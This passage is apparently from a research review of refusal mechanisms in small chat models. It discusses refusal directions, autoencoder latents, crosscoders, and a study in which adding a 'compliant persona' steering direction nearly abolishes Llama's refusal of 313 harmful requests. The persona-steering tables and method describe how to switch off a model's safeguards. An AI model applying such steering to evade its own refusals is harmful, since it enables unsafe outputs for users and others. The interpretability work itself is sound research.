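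Kazei (2026), in *Geometry of Confabulation and Refusal in Small Language Models*, found a similar pattern for factual questions that Qwen3-1.7B couldn't answer. Three refusal directions, obtained with a classifier, a sparse autoencoder and direct optimisation, were 50 to 81 degrees apart (cosines of 0.64 to 0.16). Adding any of them made most wrong answers open like a refusal, but only about a third became actual refusals. Forcing the model to begin with the same words, without steering, produced the same proportion.

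Kazei also used the autoencoder to split the refusal direction, and found one latent for the standard opening of a refusal and others for apology, official language and hedging. The opening latent alone changed the predicted first token to a refusal opener on all 30 test questions. The latents mostly represent style, as we might expect so late in the network, where activations are about to be converted into words. The different directions could therefore have similar effects simply because each promotes the same few opening words. A split at a middle layer would probably give more weight to what the request is about.

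### Refusal that depends on a persona

In *Refusal Lives Downstream of Persona in Chat Models* (2026), Zhong and Li tested whether a persona can switch refusal off in Llama 3.1 8B Instruct and Qwen 2.5 7B Instruct. They computed a "compliant persona" direction as a difference of means between two sets of prompts. One set told the model to give complete and detailed answers, and the other told it to be evasive and withhold information.

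They added this direction at layer 20 while the model read 313 harmful requests. They then tried to restore refusal, either by also adding the refusal direction or by ablating the persona direction at a single layer. The table shows how often each model refused.

| Change to the model | Llama 3.1 8B | Qwen 2.5 7B |
|---|---|---|
| None | 97.4% | 69.0% |
| Persona direction added at layer 20 | 1.6% | 31.9% |
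| Same, with refusal direction added at layer 14 | 2.6% | 23.0% |
| Same, with refusal direction added at layer 22 | 42.8% | 69.6% |
| Same, with persona direction ablated at layer 18 | 1.9% | 28.1% |
| Same, with persona direction ablated at layer 20 | 96.8% | 67.1% |
| Same, with persona direction ablated at layer 22 | 85.9% | 75.7% |
| Same, with persona direction ablated at layer 24 | 49.8% | 38.3% |
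| Same, with a random direction ablated at layer 22 | 1.6% | 32.3% |

Zhong and Li conclude that the persona controls whether the model expresses a refusal that earlier layers have already computed. Their most striking figure, the return to 96.8% in Llama, is weaker evidence than it looks, because they added the persona direction at layer 20 and then removed the component along it at the same layer, which largely undoes the addition. Ablating at layer 18 couldn't have undone it, because the addition comes later.

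The results at layers 22 and 24 are more useful. The longer the persona component stayed in Llama's residual stream, the less refusal returned, so the layers just after 20 evidently respond to that component. Adding the refusal direction at layer 22 also restored some refusals of harmful requests and caused none on 50 harmless ones. At that strength, the direction seems to help an existing tendency to refuse affect the output rather than create one.

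The persona direction may not have much to do with character. Its evasive prompts include instructions such as refusing to share any substantive information, so the contrast is partly between answering and refusing. Zhong and Li argue that the direction can't simply be cancelling refusal, because its cosine with the refusal direction was only −0.18 in Llama and −0.28 in Qwen. But a long vector with a small negative cosine can still cancel a good deal of refusal. Cheng and colleagues' results also suggest that vectors with a low cosine between them can act through the same components. A simple way to rule out direct cancellation would be to subtract the persona vector's projection onto the refusal direction before adding the vector.

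With the persona direction added, 42.2% of Llama's answers were unsafe. Another 56.2% were neither refusals nor judged harmful, and Zhong and Li describe these as typically incoherent or off-topic. The model still answered harmless questions coherently, so part of the fall in refusals may reflect a disruption that occurs only on harmful requests.

Zhong and Li also measured an "assistant axis", the difference between the model's activations in its default assistant role and in other roles. Its cosine with the refusal direction was −0.12 in Llama and −0.06 in Qwen. The identity predicts a low value if the assistant persona is equally active on harmful and harmless requests, because the persona would then cancel in the subtraction. So the low value doesn't show that refusal is independent of the persona, which could be necessary for refusal and still be absent from the refusal direction.

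This experiment makes the persona explanation more plausible, but it can't show that tuning created the persona or that the refusal behaviour predates tuning, because both models were already chat models. A more direct test would be to steer a base model towards the assistant role without mentioning harm and check whether it starts to refuse only harmful requests.

### Measured overlap with crosscoder latents

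No one appears to have published the cosine similarity between a crosscoder's refusal latents and the difference-of-means refusal direction, or how much of that direction each latent accounts for, so the comparison is still indirect.

Kassem and colleagues come closest to comparing latents with the refusal direction. In a Qwen 2.5 7B model tuned to give risky financial advice, they compared crosscoder latents with "persona vectors", which represent character traits. The latent most similar to a "refusal persona" had a cosine of 0.175 with it, well above the roughly 0.065 expected by chance from the best of 17,920 random vectors. But this latent makes the model give harmful advice, and the persona vector, unlike the refusal direction, is not a difference between harmful and harmless requests.

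They also found a separate refusal latent in their models trained on harmful advice. Adding it made the models refuse even harmless prompts, both before and after the harmful tuning, and subtracting it made them comply with harmful ones. We would expect this if the tuning put an existing refusal direction to new uses. However, their refusal test had only nine harmful prompts and four harmless ones, and the Llama model was already a chat model before the harmful tuning.

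The refusal direction could plausibly have a low cosine with every latent. When Jiralerspong and Bricken compared three persona vectors with all 131,072 latents in one of their crosscoders, the highest cosines were 0.38, 0.35 and 0.26. If a direction is the sum of perpendicular contributions, each latent's share equals the square of its cosine. A latent with a cosine of 0.38 would therefore supply only about 14%, so a direction can be made almost entirely of latents without closely resembling any of them. With dictionaries trained on the chat model alone, weighted sums of top refusal latents come close to the refusal direction, as the steering section described, but those dictionaries can't show which latents are new.

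Jiralerspong and Bricken also used their crosscoder to transfer steering vectors between models. They found the shared latents whose vectors in the first model were most similar to a persona vector, then took a weighted average of the same latents' vectors in the second. With the $\Delta_j$ as weights, the same method could predict the base model's refusal direction from the chat model's latents. Comparing this prediction with the direction measured in the base model would show how well the dictionary accounts for the change.

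The full comparison would take fairly little work in Gemma 2 2B because Minder and colleagues have released their code and crosscoders. Researchers would run one set of harmful and harmless requests through both models and collect the activations from layer 13. The best steering vector that Cheng and colleagues found in the chat model came from layer 15, so researchers would first have to check that the layer 13 direction also controls refusal.

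They could then split that direction into contributions from shared latents, contributions from chat-only latents, and the error, scale each part to the same length, and steer the chat model with each one. A latent can make up a large share of the direction but have little effect on behaviour. If the shared part caused refusals and the chat-only part did not, even a 55% share for the chat-only latents would be weak evidence of how the model refuses.
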